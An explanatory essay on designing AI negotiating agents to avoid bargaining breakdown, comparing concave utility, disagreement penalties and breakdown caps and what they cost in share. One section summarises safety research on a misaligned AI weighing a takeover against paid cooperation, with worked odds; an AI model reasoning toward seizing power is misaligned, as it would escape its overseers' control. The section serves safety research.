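# Making AI negotiators averse to breakdown: what it costs in bargaining, and whether common risk limits would help

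## Why does holding out for more risk a breakdown?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains for someone else over a price, a contract or the terms of a settlement. It is now usually a large language model with instructions and some tools. The person, firm or state it acts for is its principal, and the party or agent on the other side is its counterpart. The two sides have something to negotiate about only if a deal would leave both better off than no deal. Each side then wants a larger share of the gain.

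Suppose a seller would part with a machine for anything above 900, and a buyer would pay anything up to 1,000. A sale creates a gain of 100 whatever the price, and the price settles who gets how much of it. At 940 the seller gains 40 and the buyer 60. A party's part of the gain, given that there is a deal, is its share. If the talks end without agreement, they have broken down, and the whole gain disappears. What a party gets in a breakdown is its disagreement payoff, which in this example is zero for both: the seller still has the machine, the buyer still has the money, and neither has gained anything. (The figures are illustrative.)

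Two agents can fail to agree on a sale that would benefit both. The main way to get a better offer is to refuse a decent one, but neither agent can be sure that a refusal won't end the talks.

### Holding out as a gamble

Economists usually value a gamble by its expected utility. They multiply the utility of each outcome, its worth to the agent, by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble pays 50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which compares options only by their average payoff, prefers it. An agent with concave utility, for which each further unit adds less utility than the one before, may prefer the sure 40. If its utility is the square root of money, the sure 40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, which is half of 10. This agent takes the 40,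 and would accept any sure sum above 25 over the gamble. Both agents choose correctly given their attitudes to risk, and in bargaining the difference between those attitudes affects who gets what.

Now let the buyer's agent offer the seller's agent 40 of the 100, while the seller's agent demands 60. The seller's agent can accept, and have 40 for certain, or stand firm. Assume for the moment that standing firm can end in only two ways: the counterpart gives in completely, or the talks collapse. If the chance of collapse is p, a risk-neutral agent gains by standing firm as long as

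(1 − p) × 60 > 40, that is, p < (60 − 40)/60 = 1/3.

This agent's breakdown tolerance, the highest probability of breakdown it accepts rather than take the counterpart's current offer, is one third. In general, the tolerance is the demand minus the offer, divided by the demand minus the disagreement payoff, all measured in utility. If the buyer's agent raises its offer to 50, the tolerance of the seller's agent falls to one sixth, because there is less left to win. If the seller has a second buyer waiting at 920, the disagreement payoff is 20 instead of zero, and the tolerance at the original offer rises to one half. If the seller's agent has the square-root utility from the last paragraph and there is no second buyer, its tolerance is about 18 per cent instead of 33.

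The idea goes back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, in *Economic Warfare*, a chapter on wage disputes in a 1930 book. The threshold is often called Zeuthen's "risk limit". Harsanyi (1956) compared Zeuthen's theory with later work in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi translated the theory into modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the same outcome as the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. That outcome is the settlement that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains.

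The two theories are linked by what Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, call Zeuthen's principle, under which the party less willing to risk a conflict makes the next concession. Suppose the seller's agent opens with a higher demand of 80, against the same offer of 40. Its tolerance is (80 − 40)/80, or one half. The buyer's agent would keep 60 under its own offer and only 20 under the seller's demand, so its tolerance is (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds. The seller's agent therefore has to concede. Once it has come down to 59, its tolerance is just over 32 per cent and the buyer's just under, so the buyer's agent concedes next. Each side in turn has to make an offer with a higher product of gains than the other's. In the opening positions, the seller's demand gives 80 × 20, or 1,600, and the buyer's offer gives 40 × 60, or 2,400. For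 two risk-neutral agents, the process stops at an equal split, where the product reaches its maximum of 2,500.

This rule is too simple to describe how people or programs bargain. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that over several rounds it fits only bargainers who "almost perversely" ignore the concessions they have already seen and keep thinking only about total capitulation. Dias and Vetschera partly fix this by letting an agent expect a settlement between the two offers. If the seller's agent expects that holding out will bring 50, halfway between 40 and 60, the risk of breakdown it will accept drops from a third to (50 − 40)/50, or one fifth. That risk therefore depends on the agent's expectations as well as its attitude to risk, and an optimistic agent will accept a higher risk of breakdown than a realistic one. The simple threshold is best read as an upper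 limit for a risk-neutral agent that never expects to do better than its own demand.

The threshold also does not explain why talks would end when both sides know that a deal is worth having. Dias and Vetschera list outside events that become more likely the longer a stalemate lasts. A third party may impose terms that neither side likes, or the opportunity may vanish, as when two firms haggle over a joint bid for a piece of land and someone else buys it. Neither agent chooses such an ending or knows exactly how likely it is. If both underestimate the risk, they prolong the stalemate and are more likely to end with nothing, while an agent that alone overestimates it concedes sooner than it needs to.

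### Brinkmanship

When concessions depend on who can stand more risk, an agent has a reason to create risk. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the classic analysis of this tactic, called brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately lets a danger to both grow until the other yields. Brinkmanship lets an agent make a credible threat. The seller's agent can plausibly let a deadline come closer, or stop answering for a day, and so run a 10 or 20 per cent chance of losing the sale. A threat to walk away for certain over the difference between 40 and 60 would not be plausible, because the agent would lose the 40.

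Brinkmanship is therefore a contest over which side will tolerate more risk of breakdown. If the seller's agent will accept a risk of up to a third and the buyer's agent only up to a fifth, any deal that ends a stalemate in which the danger slowly mounts will be on the seller's terms. Both sides, including the winner, lose from the danger, because each percentage point of breakdown risk they actually run reduces their combined payoff, on average, by one of the 100 units they came to divide.

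That cost can be large even when both sides choose sensibly. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), two players each choose a level of toughness, meaning how hard to press their demands. More toughness brings a larger share of any deal but a higher chance of no deal. In the first example, the players bargain over 100, each player's share equals its part of the total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the total divided by 12. If neither player were tough at all, each would get 50 for certain, but either could then take nearly everything by being slightly tougher. The only stable outcome is a toughness of 3 on each side. The players still split every deal equally, but half of all negotiations fail, so each player averages 25.

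The 50 per cent breakdown rate comes from the formula Rasmusen chose for the example, and he shows that other formulas can bring the rate as close to zero as desired. Players still have an incentive to be tough under those formulas. A player stops gaining from being tougher only when the added risk of breakdown outweighs the larger share, and each player counts only its own loss from a breakdown when weighing the two.

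A similar trade-off appears when language models bargain with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament of over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. People from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but they tended to have longer conversations, which were associated with more breakdowns. One entrant had told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value at all. These are correlations across prompts that differed in many ways at once, and they don't measure breakdown tolerance, but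 they are some evidence that the trade-off between share and breakdown isn't unique to people.

### What changes when the negotiator is an AI agent

Companies have always had to decide how hard their negotiators should push, but they could control this only through whom they hired and what they told them. With an AI agent, they can also choose its attitude to risk, at least in principle. The tournament's overall winner had instructions to set walkaway thresholds before each negotiation, and it prepared the same way for nearly 400 of them.

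It is less clear how far a written instruction fixes the attitude. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would haggle hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The choice of model mattered more, as the stronger one got $2.68 more for the same item when selling. The instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas the tournament's entrants had time to test and refine their prompts. That may explain part of the difference, but a sentence in a prompt still doesn't reliably determine how an agent will behave.

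The second change is that a company can run copies of one agent, all with the same attitude to risk, in thousands of negotiations at the same time. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, presents this consistency as a strength, and it is one when it means that every copy prepares carefully. But if the agent misjudges how much pressure its counterparts will tolerate, every copy makes the same mistake, whereas the errors of a hundred human buyers would partly cancel out.

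Third, outsiders might be able to audit how willing an AI negotiator is to risk a breakdown, which they can't do with a human. An auditor can read a prompt or a numerical limit in the agent's code, and can run the agent through thousands of test negotiations to see when it yields. A disposition that exists only in a model's trained weights is harder to read. A counterpart may also be able to find out whatever a regulator can.

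### Where AI agents negotiate now

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, MIT Sloan reports. In a consumer trial Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human sign-off on any of them. Agents can also make purchases that don't involve much haggling. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a service through which companies give an agent a budget and decide which purchases still need a person's approval. An executive at one of Amazon's partners on the project told Shao that he expects agents to take over small, high-volume purchases entirely and humans to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

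Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"), cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how such an agent should behave. He says the difficulty is how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

In most of these uses, a breakdown is a failed purchase: the snowboard goes unsold, or the company asks another supplier. Sometimes that is the right result. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent closed at $900. The buyer gained nothing from a deal at that price, and an agent more willing to leave without one would have served them better.

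Small failures also matter much less when a principal negotiates many deals. A principal might have 1,000 sales like the one above, each with an offer of 40, a demand of 60 and a 25 per cent chance that standing firm ends the talks. Accepting every offer brings 40,000. Standing firm every time brings about 45,000 on average, and if the sales are independent of one another, the chance of ending below 40,000 is negligible. A principal with that many small deals has little reason to want a cautious agent.

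In a strike, a lawsuit or a peace negotiation, by contrast, the parties often cannot turn to anyone else, may get only one attempt, and can end up far worse off than before if they fail. Dias and Vetschera point out that bargaining models hide this when they set both sides' disagreement payoff to zero, as they routinely do. The collapse of peace talks, for example, may devastate one country much more than the other. People already use AI as an adviser in some of these disputes. Lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult chatbots arrive with unrealistic expectations of their claims, which makes cases harder to settle. In the terms used above, those clients expect too much from holding out, and so tolerate too much risk.

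A risk-neutral agent takes catastrophe into account if someone has told it the stakes. If a breakdown in the example cost the seller 500 instead of nothing, the same demand of 60 against the same offer of 40 would justify a risk of only 20/560, or about 3.6 per cent. But if that figure for the damage is wrong, or if most of the damage falls on people neither principal represents, such as the customers of a firm on strike or the civilians in a war, an agent that calculates perfectly for its principal will still run risks that are too high for everyone taken together.

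One response is to make the agent averse to breakdown, so that it accepts less breakdown risk than a risk-neutral agent would. A designer could use concave utility, an extra penalty for disagreement or a fixed ceiling on the risk. But under Zeuthen's principle, the party with the lower tolerance for this risk concedes first, so the principal of a cautious agent should expect a smaller share. A counterpart that knows about the caution also has a reason to push harder. Is the lower risk of breakdown worth these disadvantages?

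## What are the ways to make a negotiator averse to breakdown?

Concave utility, a disagreement penalty and a breakdown cap all lower an agent's breakdown tolerance. How much they lower it depends on the stakes, so an agent that is cautious in a small sale may be reckless in a large one, or the reverse.

### The three designs

The calculations below return to the seller's agent that demands 60 against an offer of 40 and, if it is risk-neutral, tolerates a one-in-three risk of breakdown. They are illustrative and rest on the same simple assumptions as the one-in-three figure.

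If an agent with concave utility has the utility function u, its tolerance is

[u(60) − u(40)] / [u(60) − u(0)].

For the square root, this gives the 18 per cent already mentioned. Research on risk-averse AI more often uses constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth. The designer chooses α, which determines how fast extra wealth loses value. If the amounts are in dollars and α is 0.01, the agent tolerates a risk of 27 per cent.

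A disagreement penalty leaves the value of money alone and subtracts a further amount, K, if the talks fail. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p) × 60 − p × K, which beats the sure 40 as long as

p < (60 − 40)/(60 + K).

A penalty as large as the whole gain, 100, gives 20/160, or 12.5 per cent.

An agent with a breakdown cap calculates its tolerance as a risk-neutral agent would, then uses that figure or the cap, whichever is lower. In this example, a cap of 5 per cent lowers the tolerance from 33 per cent to 5 per cent.

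For any single offer and demand, a designer could get the same behaviour from all three. A penalty of 49 would reproduce the square-root agent's 18 per cent, and a penalty of 340 would reproduce the cap's 5 per cent. The differences appear when the stakes change, as in this table of breakdown tolerances:

| Design | Offer 4, demand 6 | Offer 40, demand 60 | Offer 400, demand 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
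| Risk-neutral | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Square-root utility | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 33% | 27% | 1.6% |
| Penalty of 100 | 1.9% | 12.5% | 29% |
| Cap of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The CARA agent is almost risk-neutral when a few dollars are at stake and will risk hardly anything when hundreds are. A fixed penalty has the opposite effect, because a loss of 100 is ten times a gain of 10 but only a tenth of a gain of 1,000. It is therefore a poor choice for a designer who worries mainly about large disputes. The designer could instead make the penalty a fraction of the gain, or set it equal to the damage that a breakdown would do to people outside the negotiation. The second option is easy to justify, since the agent then only counts a cost that its principal would otherwise ignore.

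The square-root agent is equally cautious at every scale only if it ignores its other wealth. If it counts other wealth of 1,000, its tolerance at an offer of 40 and a demand of 60 rises to 33 per cent, and its caution almost disappears. Other wealth doesn't affect a CARA agent's tolerance.

Stakes can also rise on one side only, as when the offer stays at 40 but the agent sees a chance of 1,000. The risk-neutral agent then tolerates a 96 per cent risk of breakdown, the agent with the penalty 87 per cent and the square-root agent 80 per cent. The CARA agent tolerates 67 per cent and would not go higher for any prize, because its utility, unlike the others', has an upper limit.

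### What else changes in the agent's behaviour

Concave utility makes an agent averse to every kind of risk, including risks unrelated to breakdown, so it makes the agent too cautious for a principal who only wants fewer failed talks. Suppose the counterpart lets the seller's agent choose between a fixed price that gains 50 and an indexed price that gains either 30 or 74 with equal probability. Either choice is a deal, so neither risks breakdown, and the indexed price gains 52 on average. The square-root agent and the CARA agent both take the fixed price, while an agent with a penalty or a cap takes the indexed one, as a risk-neutral agent would.

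Penalties and caps can push an agent into deals that are worse than no deal. The seller in the example would rather keep the machine than sell it below 900, but an agent penalised 100 for failing to agree will sell at 801. An agent that follows a cap literally can't refuse even a ruinous offer if refusing carries more than a 5 per cent risk of ending the talks. Both designs therefore need a floor, a rule that the agent never accepts less than its principal's disagreement payoff. An agent with concave utility doesn't need one, because it still prefers no deal to a sure loss.

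The designs also require different information. A developer can write concave utility or a penalty into the score that an agent receives after each practice negotiation, and the agent may learn when to yield without estimating the risk of breakdown. A cap limits the probability of breakdown, so the agent has to estimate that probability before it refuses an offer. If it puts the risk at 4 per cent when the true figure is 15, it can break the cap without knowing it. Such errors are likely because breakdowns often come from outside events that neither side can predict. But a binding cap does not require an estimate of how much damage a breakdown would do. That is an advantage in a strike or a war, where a utility calculation would depend on a guess about the damage.

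### One refusal, one negotiation or a running total?

A cap must also specify whether it applies to each refusal or to the whole negotiation. A cap on each refusal gives little protection against brinkmanship, which raises the danger in small steps. Ten refusals that each carry a 5 per cent risk together create a 40 per cent chance of breakdown. Keeping the total under 5 per cent would limit each of the ten to a risk of about 0.5 per cent.

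A designer could go further and cap the chance of even one breakdown across everything the agent does. For an agent with 1,000 negotiations, a 5 per cent cap leaves about 0.005 per cent for each, so the agent would have to accept almost any offer above its floor. Such a cap makes no sense for routine purchases, where a few failures are harmless. For a dispute in which one breakdown would be a disaster, a cap on the whole negotiation seems the most sensible reading.

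Running totals exist for other kinds of risk. *RATION* (2026), a security system for AI agents, controls the measurable risks that an agent accumulates during a task. In bargaining, an agent with a running total still counts the risks it has already survived, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility ignores them because they can no longer hurt it. Once the agent with a running total has used up its allowance, it must take whatever acceptable offer is available.

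### Risk-averse AIs as a safety measure

The best-developed proposals for risk-averse AI come from work on a different danger, which is that a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might try to seize power. The idea dates back at least to 2011, when Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, considered an AI that could fight humans for resources but wasn't sure of winning. He argued that almost any goal would make such an AI averse to risking its resources, so it would prefer a credible offer of cooperation to conflict unless it was very confident of victory. He added that designers could strengthen this effect by building in more risk aversion than the AI would otherwise have.

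The fullest version is *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), written by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. They suggest that developers pay AIs to cooperate, so that a misaligned AI has something to lose. But a risk-neutral AI that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would accept only an offer of more than half the universe, and it would have little reason to believe such an offer.

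A CARA agent is far cheaper. With α at 0.01, its utility never exceeds 1, however much it owns, so a rebellion with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose the AI puts only a 51 per cent probability on humans keeping a promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates. Cooperation is then worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)),

which passes 0.5 once x is larger than 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. The AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about ten cents a day has the same value. In the terms of the bargaining example, an AI with a certain offer of $394 would hold out for the universe only if the risk of failure were below 2 per cent.

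The argument depends on the AI thinking it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. If it put the chance of payment at 50 per cent and the chance of a successful takeover at 51 per cent, no sum of money would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident of a takeover, and they expect the method to work mainly on the less powerful AIs that come before them.

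The α of 0.01 is an example, and much lower values would also work. An AI with an α of 0.000001 is practically risk-neutral when a thousand dollars is at stake, and about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the same situation. If α is too high, the AI is so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. A negotiator like this would accept the first trivial offer because it is certain.

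Their reasons for choosing CARA are also relevant to negotiators. CARA puts an upper limit on utility, and without one, some prize would always be large enough to tempt the AI. It is also the only form of risk aversion under which an agent makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor, so an AI that has saved its wages is no more willing to gamble. This helps in training, because a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.

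Finally, they argue that a sophisticated AI would find little reason to abandon CARA. A common argument against risk aversion is that good gambles become nearly safe when someone takes enough of them. But a CARA agent that would refuse each of a set of independent gambles alone would also refuse the whole set. This is good for safety but could be expensive in commerce. Suppose the risk of breakdown in each of the principal's 1,000 sales rises from 25 to 30 per cent. Standing firm every time now brings in about 42,000 on average, against 40,000 for accepting every offer, and the chance of ending up with less than 40,000 is only about one in a hundred. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 that treated the principal's money as its own would still accept every offer.

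An AI of this kind is an extremely weak bargainer under Zeuthen's principle, and Thornley and MacAskill intend it to be. It would be bargaining with humanity, or at least with its developer, who wants to buy its cooperation at a low price. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes such AIs as comparatively "cheap" to make deals with. For example, a CARA agent with the same α values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead. A company that uses an agent to sell its machines would consider the same trait a fault, because it wants a high price.

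### Whose money is the agent cautious with?

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the aversion in the Forethought paper applies only to the AI's own resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge fund trader. Most traders are cautious with their own wealth, but their employers want them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money and design salaries and bonuses to encourage this. A principal could do the same with a risk-averse AI, so the AI would not have to be a soft negotiator for its user.

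An appendix to the paper contains a payment formula, intended for training, that shows how this could work. Let X be the principal's gain from a deal. The principal pays the agent

−(1/α) × ln(1 − kX),

where k is a number small enough to keep kX below 1. The logarithm cancels the curve in the agent's utility function, so that the agent's utility rises in a straight line with the principal's gain. Suppose the offer is worth $400,000 to the principal and the demand $600,000, with α at 0.01 and k at one two-millionth. The agent earns about $22 if it accepts the offer, about $36 if it wins its demand and nothing after a breakdown. It will then tolerate a risk of exactly one third, just like a risk-neutral agent, although it would hardly risk anything if the $400,000 were its own.

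This only works if the agent cares about being paid and believes it will be. Today's commercial negotiating agents generally aren't paid, so their attitude to a principal's money has to come from training or instructions. Dhoot and colleagues tried to train the same restriction into a model through a trait that made it risk-averse "with respect to the resources under my control", but some of the caution carried over to a user's money.

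Aversion over an AI's own resources therefore does little to prevent breakdowns when it negotiates for others. A well-designed payment scheme would make it bargain as hard as any other agent. Anyone who wants fewer breakdowns has to apply the utility function, penalty or cap to the principal's gains instead, and the principal then gets worse terms because its bargaining position is weaker.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to think about whether principals should choose that position for themselves. If AI agents are proxies that represent their users, they should copy their users' attitudes to risk. If they are off-the-shelf tools for achieving good outcomes, developers should fix the agents' attitudes or keep them within narrow limits.

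In their example, Nate and Kate are each choosing a restaurant. Both value dinner at a fashionable place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the fashionable place, and both are certain of getting one at the mediocre place. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant that knew only their values and the odds would make the same choice for both, and so serve one of them badly.

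Clatterbuck and colleagues understand Kate as giving more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones. They prefer to model this separately from how much she values each dinner, rather than as concave utility. A designer could likewise build a negotiator that takes money at face value but squares the chance of success. In the sale, it would stand firm as long as 60 × (1 − p)² is greater than 40, so it would again tolerate a breakdown risk of up to about 18 per cent.

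If negotiators are proxies, users set how averse to breakdown their agents are, and a user who enjoys risk gets a tough agent. A breakdown cap fits the tool model better, since a developer can impose it on every user. The two could also be combined by letting users adjust the setting up to a ceiling they can't change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, built a similar setting for the risk of harmful text, which lets users choose how risk-averse a single model should be without retraining it.

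### Proposals for negotiating agents in particular

Published proposals to build any of the three designs into AI negotiators are hard to find. Research on conflict between AI systems has mainly explored other ideas. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats failed bargaining between powerful AIs as a possible catastrophe. It suggests that the parties could settle a dispute by simulating the conflict instead of fighting it, or commit to a fair split before they commit to threats. It also discusses giving an agent a substitute goal, so that a threat carried out against it does no real harm. It does not propose concave utility, a disagreement penalty or a breakdown cap.

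Later work has continued in that direction. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's code and renegotiate a bad outcome, however aggressively they bargain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) examines agents that fail to agree because they have incompatible ideas of a fair deal. It proposes making agents more flexible about those ideas, and reports a trade-off between cooperating robustly and avoiding exploitation. A breakdown-averse agent would face the same trade-off.

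One likely reason for the gap is that these researchers look for changes that a self-interested party would want to adopt. On its own, breakdown aversion would weaken that party's position. Researchers have at least begun to measure the trait. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) tests risk aversion in AI models with scenarios that include one where the model is an assistant that negotiates or schedules for someone.

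## How much of the share does breakdown aversion cost?

According to standard bargaining theory, breakdown aversion can reduce an agent's share by a few per cent or by nearly all of it. Against a risk-neutral counterpart, an agent with square-root utility gets a third of the gain instead of half. Against the same counterpart, a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 gets 44 per cent of a gain of $100, but less than a tenth of 1 per cent of a gain of $1 million.

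### Nash's solution

In 1950, Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. His theory does not model offers and refusals. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes the conditions. First, no other possible deal would be better for both parties. Second, parties in identical situations get equal utility. Third, removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the settlement. Fourth, the settlement does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, since doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged.

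The one rule that survives picks the deal with the largest product of gains over disagreement. If an agent with utility u gets x out of 100 and its counterpart, with utility v, gets the rest, the rule maximises

[u(x) − u(0)] × [v(100 − x) − v(0)].

If two risk-neutral parties divide 100 and one gets x, the product of their utilities is x × (100 − x), which peaks at an equal split. If one agent instead has square-root utility, an equal split yields √50 × 50, or about 354. The product reaches its maximum of about 385 (√33.3 × 66.7) when that agent gets about 33 and the counterpart 67.

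Kannai (1977), Roth (1979) and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) established the general result that if one party becomes more averse to every gamble and nothing else changes, the other party does better. Volij and Winter call it one of the most frequently quoted results in the field. They also point out that it isn't obvious why the parties' attitude to gambles should matter, since in Nash's model they agree on a division in which both the sum and the shares are certain.

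In one model from *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986), two parties take turns making offers, and the talks may break down before they agree. This risk of breakdown is the missing gamble. As the risk becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

Suppose each refusal carries a 1 per cent risk of ending the talks. A risk-neutral counterpart would give up 1 per cent of its expected share to avoid that risk. An agent with square-root utility would give up about 2 per cent, because a 2 per cent cut in money lowers its utility by only about 1 per cent. Whoever makes an offer can reduce the other side's share by the amount that side would give up to avoid the risk. The division is stable only where both sides would give up the same amount. If the agent's share is x out of 100, 2 per cent of x must equal 1 per cent of 100 − x,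 so x is again 33.3. The exact figures at a 1 per cent risk are 33.7 if the agent makes the first offer and 33.0 if the counterpart does.

In this model the first offer is always accepted, so the talks never break down. The risk of breakdown affects the division only because both sides know that refusing an offer would expose them to it. In Rasmusen's toughness model, where talks do fail, the more risk-averse player also gets the smaller share.

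### What each design gives up

The following illustrative calculations assume that the counterpart is risk-neutral and knows how the agent works, that both sides have a disagreement payoff of zero, and that the amount in any deal is certain. For concave utility and the disagreement penalty, they use the same method as above, finding the division at which both sides would give up the same amount to avoid a small risk of breakdown.

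An agent with a disagreement penalty stands to lose its share and the penalty as well. Let the penalty be K times the total gain. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of breakdown, the agent would pay 1 per cent of its share plus 1 per cent of the penalty. Setting this equal to 1 per cent of the counterpart's share gives the agent

(1 − K)/2

of the gain. A penalty of a tenth of the gain leaves the agent with 45 per cent, and a penalty of half the gain leaves it with 25 per cent. Once the penalty is as large as the gain, the agent gets nothing, and beyond that point only a floor stops it from paying for the privilege of a deal.

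A real loss has the same effect as an artificial one. A risk-neutral agent whose principal would lose 50 in a breakdown also gets only 25 out of 100, because its disagreement payoff is worse. This is a problem for the most principled version of the penalty, which sets it equal to the damage a breakdown would do to outsiders. In a strike or a war, that damage can easily be larger than the gain the parties are dividing. If an agent counted all of that damage and its counterpart counted none, the agent's principal would lose its whole gain to the counterpart.

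For the CARA agent, the same method gives the equation

e^(αx) + αx = 1 + αG,

where G is the total gain and x the amount the agent receives. With α at 0.01, the agent gets $44 out of $100, about $218 out of $1,000, $457 out of $10,000 and $921 out of $1 million. Beyond $1,000, each tenfold increase in the stakes adds less than $240 to what it gets. The agent is a competent negotiator for second-hand furniture and a disastrous one for a company merger.

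That holds only if the agent treats the principal's gain as its own money, and it also depends on the size of α relative to the stakes. An agent with an α of 0.000001, which is also consistent with Thornley and MacAskill's argument, gets 49.9 per cent of $10,000, 44 per cent of $1 million and 4.6 per cent of $100 million. A developer who wanted risk-averse AI for safety reasons could therefore choose a value of α that costs users almost nothing in everyday deals, even if the agent were also somewhat risk-averse about the users' money.

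| Design | Share of $100 | Share of $10,000 | Share of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square-root utility | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 44% | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| Fixed penalty of $100 | 0% | 49.5% | almost 50% |
| Penalty of half the gain | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cap of 5%, extreme opening demands | about 5% | about 5% | about 5% |

The last row needs a different method because Nash's formula requires a utility function, and a breakdown cap isn't one. An agent with this cap is risk-neutral about a 4.9 per cent risk of breakdown but won't accept a 5.1 per cent risk for any prize. Zeuthen's process of concessions, which leads to Nash's solution when both sides have ordinary utility functions, still works here because it requires only each side's breakdown tolerance.

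Suppose each side knows the other's tolerance and both open by demanding all 100. The counterpart has no cap, and accepting the agent's demand would leave it with nothing, so it tolerates any risk. The agent tolerates only 5 per cent, so it has to concede. When the agent has come down to 60, the counterpart would lose 60 of the 100 it demands by accepting, so its tolerance is 60 per cent. At 20, its tolerance is 20 per cent. The agent has to keep conceding until its demand is just under 5, when the counterpart becomes the less tolerant side and gives way, leaving the agent with about 5.

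The result is the same if the counterpart also has a cap, of 6 per cent. The agent still concedes until the counterpart's tolerance drops below 5 per cent, which again happens at a demand of 5. A difference of one percentage point between the caps thus produces a division of 95 to 5. (Equal caps are a separate problem, since neither side is then the less tolerant one.)

Such an extreme outcome requires extreme opening demands. If the counterpart opens with an offer of 40, the same agent ends with about 43 (40 plus 5 per cent of the remaining 60). If the opening offer is 48 or more, the cap doesn't reduce the agent's share, because the two sides are so close that even a risk-neutral agent would tolerate little risk over the difference.

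The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each refusal or to the whole negotiation. In the game of alternating offers with a 1 per cent risk at each refusal, a 5 per cent cap on each refusal never comes into play, and the agent gets about half. If the cap covers the combined risk from all of the agent's refusals, the agent can refuse five times and must then take whatever the counterpart offers. A counterpart that knows this can reason backwards from the last refusal. Each refusal the agent has left is worth about one unit to it, so it gets 4.8 if the counterpart makes the first offer and 5.7 if it makes the first offer itself. This is close to the result from Zeuthen's rule, although the two calculations have little in common. A cap on the whole negotiation gives the best protection against breakdown, but in this game the agent loses nearly all of the share it would otherwise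 get.

These numbers are uncertain because they assume Nash's bargaining solution. The main alternative is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could have hoped for. Under that solution, the square-root agent gets 38 per cent instead of 33, and an agent with a floor and a penalty of half the gain gets 40 per cent instead of 25. The CARA agent gets slightly less than under Nash's solution, 3.4 per cent of $10,000. Breakdown aversion reduces the agent's share under both solutions, but the size of the loss depends on which one better describes real bargaining.

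### Only some kinds of risk aversion weaken an agent

The classic result concerns an agent that is more averse to every gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the result can fail when the agent is more averse to almost every gamble. They construct a bargainer that is more cautious than another about all gambles except those that could end in breakdown or in a deal barely better than breakdown. This bargainer can be tougher than the less cautious one against every opponent. In their illustration, the weak party badly wants a deal but hardly cares which deal it gets.

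An agent with a disagreement penalty is risk-neutral when choosing between a fixed and an indexed price, yet it gives up a large part of its share. Rausser and Simon's work suggests that removing an agent's caution about everything else would do little to reduce this loss, because aversion to breakdown is what weakens the agent.

Other exceptions arise when the deal itself is risky. If an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will sign. Volij and Winter trace this point to Roth and Rothblum (1982).

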